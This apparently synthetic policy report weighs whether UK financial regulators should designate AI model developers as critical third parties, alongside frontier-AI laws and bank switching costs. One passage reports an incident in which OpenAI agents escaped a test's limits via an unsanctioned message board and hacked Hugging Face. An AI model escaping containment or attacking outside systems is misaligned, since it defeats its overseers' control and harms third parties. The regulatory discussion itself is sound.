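The Treasury can designate a developer only if it judges that the developer passes the legal test. If the evidence on a developer is still thin at the end of December, the Treasury cannot lawfully designate it just to meet the parliamentary committee's deadline. Mills's proposals may also go beyond existing law, and any change to the FCA's statutory powers would need government action.

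### Specialist developers and integrated providers

Calls to oversee "AI providers" can refer to two measures. The authorities could designate specialist developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Or they could extend their existing oversight of designated integrated providers to the model services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The table shows what each measure would achieve by itself in the UK, assuming regulators do not already treat the cloud companies' model services as systemic.

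| How a bank gets its model | If the UK only designates OpenAI and Anthropic | If the UK only widens oversight of the cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Oversight can cover the model service | No direct oversight of the model service |
| Gemini, through Google Cloud | No change | Oversight can cover the model service |
| An OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure | Oversight can reach OpenAI, but not Microsoft's part in the service | Oversight can reach Microsoft's part, and OpenAI only through Microsoft |
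| An open-weight model, on rented servers | No change | No change, since the bank runs the model itself |

Regulators that designated OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore still have to decide whether the use of Google's Gemini in finance made it a systemic service. A bank that uses Gemini to screen payments would be no better protected, and the regulators would have learned nothing about how Google tests a new version before banks receive it.

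Extending oversight of Google Cloud, which is already designated, to Gemini would be easier than designating Anthropic, which would have to qualify on its models alone. Regulators might therefore cover Gemini before Claude even if banks depended more on Claude.

Taking only the easier step could distort competition, because Google would have to meet resilience duties for its model service while Anthropic sold a rival service without them. Designating only the specialists could give Google the advantage, and would put the duties on companies that lack Google's other sources of income. It would be fairer to judge every model service, whoever sells it, by how many financial firms use it for work they cannot stop and what would happen if it failed.

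Widening oversight at an integrated provider might still not cover the people who build the model. The doubts that Clancy and Pielichata reported about control through EU subsidiaries also apply to AI. Google Cloud EMEA Limited can explain how it keeps Gemini available to banks, but if a new version starts to miss fraudulent payments, the explanation may have to come from Google DeepMind, which is on neither list.

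## The case for keeping to present cloud oversight

The opposing view is that financial authorities should oversee the hosting services they have already designated, and wait for evidence before adding model services. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England gave the clearest official version of this view in a letter of 1 April 2026, answering the Treasury Committee's call to designate the major AI providers. She accepted that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. But she saw no sign that financial firms had yet adopted advanced AI, such as generative models or autonomous agents, in a way that posed a systemic risk. She warned that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

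Breeden therefore did not object in principle to designating an AI developer. Her case for waiting depends on how banks use AI, and it weakens as that use changes.

### The Financial Policy Committee's evidence

Breeden drew on the work of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee considered four sources of risk: banks' and insurers' own use of AI, its use in financial markets, operational problems at AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. It found little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions, such as whom to lend to or insure, or for their main trading and investment work. This was partly because firms found advanced systems hard to interpret and predict, and judged that the risks of giving them more important work outweighed the gains.

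Firms could become less cautious, however. The committee thought adoption might accelerate significantly as the technology improved. It also doubted that firms would always weigh the harm to others, such as more payments fraud across the system, when deciding whether to deploy AI agents. That doubt is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies heavily on each bank's own judgement.

By July the committee was more worried about AI, though mainly about its use in attacks. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it judged that rapid progress in frontier models had significantly increased the risks from cyber and operational weaknesses. Models can increasingly find and exploit software flaws at scale, so firms must repair their systems faster and more often, and a badly managed repair can cause an outage. The committee concluded that the UK needed to put its critical third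 party regime into operation. The Treasury announced the first four designations three days later.

The July findings strengthen the case for overseeing cloud companies, which must repair machines that many banks share. The findings are weaker evidence for designating model services as critical providers, because an attacker can use a model against a bank that has never bought one.

In November the committee turned to AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's concern that agents at different institutions could respond to similar information and so amplify market swings and cash shortages. Supplier oversight would do little to prevent such herding.

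More recent evidence on banks' suppliers gives the narrow view less support. Outside suppliers now account for 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The figure does not show how many of those systems use frontier models or share a developer, so it cannot establish whether any one developer is systemic. But it does mean Breeden's April assessment needs regular checking.

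### Why the Treasury wants a short list

HM Treasury describes its approach as "targeted and proportionate" and aims to bring only the most critical suppliers into the regime. Rachel Blake, then the minister responsible, told the Treasury Committee the same in July, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Three regulators must jointly oversee every company in the regime, so adding a developer whose failure would do little damage would leave them less time to oversee Amazon's data centres.

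The list of critical third parties can be short because banks remain responsible for all their suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) confirms that firms must still do their own due diligence, manage the risks and plan for failures. A bank that screens payments with Claude should therefore already know what it would do if Claude stopped working. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says critical third party status "is not the boundary of what matters", because the Bank of England also expects resilience from other important technology suppliers.

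Banks also have some help with this work. Breeden pointed to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together authorities and industry. Its AI taskforce has published a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, and two severe cyber scenarios for firms to use in their tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on managing model risk also cover AI.

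These measures apply mainly to the banks. A small bank can plan for an outage at OpenAI but has little power to make OpenAI explain how it tests a new version. The largest banks may be able to negotiate for that information.

Oversight of cloud companies fills part of the gap, because making their data centres more reliable also helps banks that use models running there. It doesn't help banks that use models running at SpaceX, and it would not catch a faulty new version of a model.

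### The industry's case for control and choice

The technology industry has not opposed critical-provider oversight as such. In June 2026, techUK, a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, urged the government to make the first designations "without further delay" (*Advanced AI deployments are laying the foundations for long-term economic growth*, 2026). The four cloud companies also responded politely to their designation in July. AWS promised to comply, and Google Cloud said the framework could improve resilience if the authorities implemented it effectively and engaged with industry. However, these comments appeared in the Treasury's press release, where the companies were unlikely to complain.

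techUK's November report, *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend*, is about how financial firms can stay in control of technology they do not own. In its event page for the launch, techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026), the association asks how a firm can keep serving customers if a supplier changes its terms, retires a model or suffers an outage. Its answer is that firms need capability, control and choice at a proportionate cost. "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign," as the report puts it in a line that Wraight quotes.

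A bank might negotiate a contract that requires a year's notice before a developer withdraws a model, and design its fraud screening so that staff can switch to a rival's model without rebuilding the system. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) lists contract terms on model withdrawal and more consistent checks on suppliers among the recommendations. techUK had already called on technology companies in June to be more open about changes to their models.

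If customers could switch quickly between models, the case for designating any one developer would be weaker, provided that rival developers had enough capacity for all the new customers. techUK's members also have a commercial interest in the argument, since it supports letting banks continue to buy from global suppliers.

Nor does techUK argue that oversight should stop at the cloud. In July it backed a plan the government had commissioned from Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group. According to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the plan found that the UK's present approach to AI in finance was working well and should not change. But the plan also called for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers" under the critical third party regime, and techUK expected regulators to look increasingly beyond hosting. The industry's position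 is therefore closer to Breeden's than to a permanent exemption for AI.

Cost and duplication are further reasons not to extend oversight beyond cloud services. Google Cloud's staff may have to explain the same data centre to both the EU and the UK authorities, and DORA also requires designated suppliers to pay oversight fees. If both sets of authorities began to examine Gemini, Google would have to explain that to each of them as well.

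The FCA acknowledges that a supplier may also fall under similar regimes abroad, including DORA, and says that the UK regulators have signed a memorandum of understanding to coordinate and share information. This could spare suppliers some repeated questions, but it cannot remove the differences between the two sets of rules. Even so, duplication is a better argument for aligning the rules than for leaving model services out of oversight, because cloud companies already face duplication for hosting.

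### Could designation make banks less careful?

If regulators designated a developer as a critical provider, a bank's purchasing team might assume that regulators had vetted it. If many banks assumed this, they would check the developer less and buy from it more, which would increase the concentration risk that led to its designation.

Blake wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services and does not reduce banks' responsibilities. The FCA adds that designation is not the same as authorisation, the permission a bank needs before it can do business.

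The legal position is clear, but it may not determine how banks behave. Wraight reports that 81% of respondents to the 2026 survey said they relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for external AI systems. Firms that already take a supplier's word could easily take comfort from a government list too. But if their checks are that light, they have fewer checks to give up, and a regulator with the power to question the developer might learn more than they do. The risk of false comfort also applies to AWS and the other cloud companies, and the authorities judged it worth accepting there. The better remedy is for bank supervisors to test whether banks still do their own checks.

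### Could compliance costs protect the largest suppliers?

Oversight takes lawyers, engineers and management time, and a large company can spread these costs over more sales. If oversight cost every supplier £5 million a year, a company with sales of £10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with sales of £50 million would spend 10%. A rule meant to reduce the dangers of relying on a few suppliers could therefore make it harder for new ones to compete.

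The Treasury's selective approach partly answers this objection. A small developer with few financial customers is unlikely to be among the most critical suppliers, so it would normally bear none of the cost. But small companies can still be designated, as Form3, a payments specialist far smaller than Amazon, was in November. A young AI developer could be too, if a major payment system came to depend on it. Its duties would at least be narrow, because they would cover only its systemic services.

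For most small developers, each bank's separate checks are probably the bigger obstacle. A developer that wants to sell to 20 banks may have to answer 20 similar questionnaires. Rees and Dhawan propose a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would examine a developer once against agreed standards, and regulators would accept the certificate as evidence of basic due diligence. techUK thinks this could greatly reduce duplicated work. But unlike designation, such a certificate would be a judgement on the supplier, so it would carry more risk of false comfort.

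### Evidence that would justify going further

The hypothetical findings below show how Breeden's test, a threat to financial stability, might apply.

| What regulators find | Would it justify designating the developer? |
|---|---|
| Nearly all banks use one developer's model, but only to draft and summarise documents | No. An outage would slow staff without stopping essential services |
| Several large banks approve payments with the model and could not replace it for a week | Yes. One failure could disrupt payments for millions of people |
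| The same banks have tested a replacement and can all switch within an hour | Probably not, as long as the replacement can handle their combined demand |
| Only one payment system uses the model, but most banks rely on that system | Yes, if the system cannot run safely without the model |
| Trading agents at many firms all sell the same bonds, though the model works as intended | No. Rules on how firms use the agents would be a better fit |

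Regulators would need to find such a dependence early enough to act on it. The Bank and the FCA run their AI survey only every two years, and a UK designation usually takes about six months after the Treasury writes to the supplier. If banks moved payments onto one model early in 2027, the next survey might not reveal it until late 2028, and a designation might not follow until 2029. Anyone who favours waiting for evidence should therefore support collecting it more often.

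From March 2027, UK firms must submit reports on their outside suppliers, which could shorten the delay. The reports will be most useful if firms name the model as well as its seller, because a purchase through a cloud catalogue can hide the developer. MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026) notes that techUK also wants the government to strengthen regulators' technical capacity. Regulators would need that expertise to judge whether a bank could run its payments on a different model.

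## The case for a separate law on frontier AI

Critical-provider oversight protects the services that financial firms buy. Several committees of the UK Parliament and some members of the US Congress instead want a law that applies to the most capable AI models, whoever uses them. An AI model can do serious harm before it has any customers, while its developer is training or testing it, and the victim may be a hospital or a power company rather than a bank. Financial authorities could therefore designate every large AI developer as a critical provider without addressing some of the worst dangers.

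Critical-provider oversight aims for operational resilience, while a frontier AI law would aim for AI safety. The UK government defines AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*). A model that answers every request on time is resilient, even if criminals are using it to break into a hospital's computers.

### Harm before the first customer

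In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

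Critical-provider oversight would have done little here, even if the Treasury had designated OpenAI. An internal test is not a service to anyone, so it could not be one of the company's systemic services. In the EU, a developer that used a powerful model only in-house, perhaps to write code and design its successor, would have no financial customers for that model and would fall far below the 10% thresholds.

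Integrated providers are a partial exception. If an escaped agent at Google got into the servers that Google rents to banks, the overseers of Google Cloud would have good reason to ask how the company separates its experiments from its customers' systems. But their aim would be to protect the hosting, so if the same agent attacked a water company instead, the incident would be outside their remit.

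Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares AI models to aircraft. If engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing and still wanted to sell it, governments would regulate its design as well as its use. By the same reasoning, rules for banks, hospitals and other users of AI may come too late. But regulating the design of AI models would be harder, because aviation regulators have decades of crash investigations and agreed tests to draw on. Rough notes that experts still disagree about what risks AI poses, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

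The UK government accepts part of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks. The government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan also said developers should not release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks. That advice would not have prevented the July incident, which happened during testing.

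### "Guardrails for growth"

The fullest British case for a new law comes from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered them the same day. The committee published its first report on 18 November.

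The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The table lists them alongside what the Treasury could achieve by designating a developer as a critical third party. The committee did not make this comparison.

| Gap the committee found | Would designation fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | No. The test for designation is financial stability |
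| No legal power to obtain access to models | Partly. Regulators could demand information about systemic services |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly. Testing would concern the resilience of those services |
| Too few controls on training, containment and internal use | Ordinarily no |
| No safety evidence required before release | No |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Only for incidents that affect systemic services |
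| No power to restrict or halt a model's deployment | At most for services to financial firms |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No specific protection |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. The committee pointed out that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open-weight models, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control. Designation does not help when a bank runs such a model itself. A law on frontier AI could require safety checks before a developer publishes weights, but only if the developer is within the law's reach. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, which the committee described as outside the UK's jurisdiction.

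Most of these gaps exist because developers currently cooperate by choice. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident, and it cannot compel a developer to act when they disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The lack of an agreed threshold for those risks would be the hardest gap to close. Without one, even a regulator with strong powers would have to improvise a standard for each new model.

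The committee did not think one law could deal with everything, and suggested that five approaches might be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for using models to cause harm, and an international convention. Of these, the duty to prevent harm differs most from critical-provider oversight, because it would apply however many customers a developer had.

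Another parliamentary committee had reached a similar view on human rights grounds. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examines problems with legal protection before, during and after an AI system's deployment. Woollacott (2026) reported in September, in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, that the committee wants an AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain. Discrimination by a lending model, for example, would concern the committee even if the model never failed and no bank was in danger.

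### The AI clause in the UK's cyber bill

The government is adding AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a quicker route than a new AI law. It introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the House of Commons' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill updates the rules that protect essential services from cyber attacks and computer failures. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill extends direct regulation to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and designated "critical suppliers".

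A critical supplier under this Bill differs from a critical third party in finance. As introduced, the Bill allows a regulator to designate a company that supplies a regulated organisation if an incident in the supplier's systems could disrupt essential services and significantly harm the economy or daily life. The sectors include energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure, but not banking. A developer that sold its model only to banks would not obviously qualify, but one that sold it to a large data centre operator might.

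On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the Bill against emerging AI risks, including loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight. The government also planned to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. It tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again.

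Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, and could sanction companies that refused. She also argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, even an open-weight one, the developer could fall within scope as a critical supplier.

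The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can take a broad power for a narrow purpose. The difference matters most for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the energy company and no way of knowing that it uses their model. The suppliers that financial authorities have designated sell services to identifiable customers, so treating these developers as suppliers would stretch the idea well beyond those cases.

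By late October 2026, the Bill had reached its final stage for substantive amendments. Much of it will also need secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under an Act, before it takes effect. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to make such regulations for the AI powers too, and to consult industry. Developers therefore face a wide power, and the government has yet to specify what it will require of them in practice.

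### Breadth, haste and late models

Smith's main complaint is about democratic scrutiny. She expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. The Cabinet Office had promised to work through the detail with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures, but the government tabled the clause only a week later. The planned consultation will give industry another chance to comment, but it is a poor substitute for debate in Parliament, which can normally accept or reject regulations but not amend them.

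Besides the AI clause, the government proposed another significant late addition in August, a power to order organisations in critical sectors to stop using a technology supplier on national security grounds. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. The proposal adapts powers that the government used to restrict Huawei equipment in 5G networks, but drops some of their transparency safeguards. Martin does not describe the new power as limited to hardware, so a minister might in principle use it against an AI developer.

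The practical advantage of a broad clause is that AI changes quickly, and a law that listed today's dangers in detail might soon be out of date. The business committee itself wants regulation to become more flexible. But giving ministers that flexibility makes it hard for developers to predict what they will have to do, and cautious developers may launch later in the UK as a result.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith considers such delays dangerous because defenders need the best models to repair software as fast as attackers find its flaws. She gives the example of a vulnerability that OpenAI's tools had uncovered that week in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

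The figures are only limited evidence against a frontier AI law. The UK had no such law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7% rate. The EU does have an AI law, and its rate was four percentage points higher, but its privacy and competition rules may account for some of that difference. The figures also don't distinguish models released late from those never released. They show that developers already treat the UK and the EU as markets they can serve later, which gives lawmakers there a reason to make new duties clear and proportionate.

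### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI in many settings and has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties for these models have applied since August 2025. All developers must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

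Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber attacks.

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer can argue that its model should not count despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

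"Systemic" means something different in the AI Act than in finance. DORA treats a supplier as critical because of who depends on it, whereas the AI Act bases systemic risk on what a model can do and how widely its effects can spread, including effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose 200 banks screen payments with a small, specialised fraud model, while no bank uses a new frontier model. The fraud model's supplier might qualify as critical under DORA but not have the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, and the reverse would be true of the frontier developer.

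The AI Act also applies earlier in a model's life than DORA does. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It must also assess risks from the model's development. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that kept its most capable model in-house might therefore avoid these duties, at least while it sold nothing that depended on the model.

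### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July because they wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says they included independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger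 state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval would resemble a medicines regulator's decision on a new drug. It would come much earlier than designation, which follows only after financial firms have come to depend on a supplier. Both MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to verify models.

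The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, comes closest to addressing the complaint about internal use. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a law, Hugging Face might have had a clearer claim against OpenAI over the July incident.

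The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. For an integrated provider, inputs might well include the computing power in its own data centres, which it also rents to banks.

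The draft's greatest weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, many duties would not apply until September 2028. The White House is moving faster through its SI Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

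### Whether both kinds of oversight can run together

Supporters of designation can accept the whole case for an AI law and reply that the two are compatible. The EU already has both. The lead overseer under DORA can examine how Google Cloud EMEA Limited keeps its services available to banks, while the AI Office can examine how Google assesses the risks of Gemini. Together they can question both the hosting business and the people who train the model, which neither could easily do alone.

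Each authority would also have information the other needed. If a frontier AI regulator learned that a new version of a model could leak confidential data, it might not know which banks used that version for essential work, but the financial authorities' registers could help to identify them. If banks suddenly moved towards one developer, the financial authorities could tell the AI regulator, which would then know where a flaw could do the most damage. These benefits depend on a legal route for sharing confidential information and on staff at each authority who understand the other's work.

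The obvious drawback is that regulators may duplicate one another's work. The AI Act requires developers to secure the infrastructure of their largest models, and a DORA overseer may examine the security of the same data centres. UK financial regulators and the regulators under the cyber bill may also examine it. The authorities could reduce the burden by accepting one another's evidence, as long as each could still ask about risks the others had not considered.

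A safety regulator and a resilience overseer could still both miss some problems. If a new version of a model began to miss 5% more fraudulent payments, a safety regulator concerned with catastrophic harm might consider the fault too minor, while a resilience overseer might see a service that was running normally. The business committee has requested a strategy on how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. That strategy would need to make somebody responsible for such faults, and ensure that financial authorities received a warning if an AI regulator planned to restrict a model on which banks relied.

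The reply rebuts the claim that financial oversight addresses the wrong problem and so should not extend to AI models at all. A law on dangerous capabilities would not ensure that a bank could process payments when a model failed. The UK's financial powers already exist, so there is also no good reason to delay a justified designation until an AI law is passed. But designation is not a substitute for an AI law, even though the two are compatible. Even if every financial authority fully used its present powers, nobody would have to check a model that a developer kept for itself.

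The table shows how far each law or proposal extends. The entries for the UK cyber bill assume that ministers use the AI clause as broadly as Smith fears, and those for the American bills assume that Congress passes them.

| Law or proposal | Hosting | Model service | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes, at designated suppliers | Yes, if a designated supplier sells it to financial firms | No | No |
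| UK critical third party regime | Yes, if it is a systemic service | Only if regulators treat it as a systemic service | Ordinarily no | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Yes, including data centres | Possibly, if the developer is a critical supplier | Possibly, through required tests | Uncertain until ministers make regulations |
| EU AI Act | Only the security of the largest models' own infrastructure | Yes, with extra duties for the largest models | Partly, for models that the developer will sell | Largely no, if the model stays in-house |
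| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | No | Yes, and MONITOR requires approval before release | Indirectly, through outside evaluation | No government evaluators inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act | No | Yes, with tests before release | Yes, through possible limits on growth and inputs | Yes, with tests before internal deployment |

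## Whether banks can replace a failed cloud or model

The case for overseeing model services depends on banks being unable to replace a failed model quickly. If they could all switch to another within minutes, an outage at one developer would be a nuisance, however many banks used it. A failed cloud is a different problem because the cloud company may hold a bank's records as well as run its software. The number of firms that use AI therefore matters less than how much important work they give outside suppliers and how long a replacement would take.

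### What UK firms told their regulators

The fullest UK evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October. It covers 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed a longer version with detailed questions about AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that the respondents and scope had changed since earlier rounds, which limits direct comparison. The results describe only the firms that took part.

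Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Their share of highly material systems rose faster, from 35% to 53%.

The 53% of highly material systems that came from outside suppliers is a share of a small group. Wraight notes that firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material, compared with 16% two years earlier. Out of every 1,000 systems in the 2026 survey, about 70 were highly material, and about 37 of those came from outside suppliers. In 2024, the numbers were 160 and 56. Highly material systems from outside suppliers therefore fell as a share of all the AI systems that firms use.

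The number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must still have grown by more than half since 2024, because firms reported more highly material systems in total and the outside suppliers' share of them rose by half. Some of that growth may come from the change in respondents. The ten firms with the most AI systems also accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. If two or three of the largest firms began to rate their systems more strictly, the percentages could move without any change in what the industry depends on.

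A system can be "highly material" to one firm without being systemic. A fraud filter, for example, may be vital to one small insurer and irrelevant to everyone else. Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems, and the other 44% may include older techniques that a specialist software company could supply.

The answers about AI agents support the Bank's view in April that firms were still cautious. Among the 105 firms that completed the longer survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the following year. If an agent that helps programmers stops working, a bank can usually wait for it to be restored.

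However, firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for their own. This makes replacement harder, because a bank that does not know how its current system treats unusual payments cannot easily tell whether another would treat them the same way. Some 54% of respondents had difficulty applying the principles of model risk management, the checks that banks make on their models, to suppliers' models. Firms also expect the problem to grow, with 40% rating critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now and 63% giving it that rating for the next one to three years.

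### How many firms share a supplier

According to DIGIT, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The Bank of England's earlier *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three at 73% for cloud and 44% for models, so the supply of models was much less concentrated at that time.

A supplier's share of relationships is only a rough guide to how much an outage would affect banks. Suppose ten banks each name two cloud suppliers, and all ten name Amazon. Amazon then has half of the 20 relationships, but its failure could affect every bank. A bank that runs its payments on Amazon's servers also counts the same as one that keeps old marketing videos there.

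Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* surveyed financial firms, their suppliers and regulators around the world. OpenAI's models were the most common, used by 76% of the financial firms, followed by Google's at 57% and Anthropic's at 35%. Fifteen percent used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The top three cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms.

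The first two model figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of the firms must have used both OpenAI and Google. This is encouraging because these firms already have contracts and some experience with both suppliers. But a firm may use one model to write software and the other to draft letters to customers, in which case it has not prepared either model to replace the other. The 76% figure is very high for one developer, but it counts any use of that developer's models, however trivial.

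Central banks have begun to treat these shared suppliers as a financial stability issue. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to operational risk. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* similarly found that advances in frontier AI were connecting financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers.

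*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a longer study in the ECB's review, warns that a shared technology links firms that use it for different purposes. Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise loan applications and an investment fund uses the same model to read company accounts. Accountants often put losses in brackets. If a new version of the model starts to read those figures as profits, the bank will lend too freely and the fund will pay too much for shares. Each may look for the cause in its own systems first.

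According to the study, a bank could also lose money because of AI without buying any, since AI is changing the businesses of many companies that borrow from banks or sell shares to investors. Supplier oversight would not reduce that risk.

According to EconoTimes, the study draws on recent surveys, information from banks and investment funds, and other new research. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, according to Eurostat, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Anthropic's index of activity on Claude.ai shows that people handed over more of their work between January and August 2025, as the share of interactions about tasks that were automated rose from 27% to 39%. The study also introduces an indicator of companies' exposure to AI, which was highest in information technology and finance.

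These measures of adoption and exposure can show that a shared fault would reach more firms than before, but not whether those firms could work around it. The study warns that its surveys are not directly comparable because they define AI differently and question different groups. It recommends both stronger oversight of critical providers and better data on AI use. Better data would help authorities decide how far that oversight should go.

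### Moving to another cloud

A bank that wants to leave a cloud company must first move its data. Copying 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes more than four and a half days, even if nothing goes wrong. If the old cloud has already failed, the bank may not be able to copy anything. It therefore needs an up-to-date copy elsewhere before the failure, and it must keep paying to store and refresh that copy.

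The bank must then rebuild the environment its software runs in, including the rules on who may see which records, the links between programs, and the settings that add servers when demand rises. Each cloud company handles these differently. Some also sell databases that no rival offers, so a program written for one of them may need rewriting. The bank's engineers may have spent years learning one company's tools, and they would have to run essential services on unfamiliar ones during an emergency.

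A full move therefore takes a large bank months or years. Its realistic protection against an outage is to keep a second version of its most important services running, either at another site of the same cloud company or with a competitor. Using another site is cheaper and covers a fire or a local power failure, but only using a competitor protects the bank if the whole cloud company fails or withdraws its service.

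### Moving to another model

Changing models looks far easier than changing cloud providers. The bank's program sends text to an API and receives text in return, so a programmer may be able to redirect it to a rival's API in an afternoon, and few records have to move. If the bank uses the model to summarise long documents, it may need to do little else.

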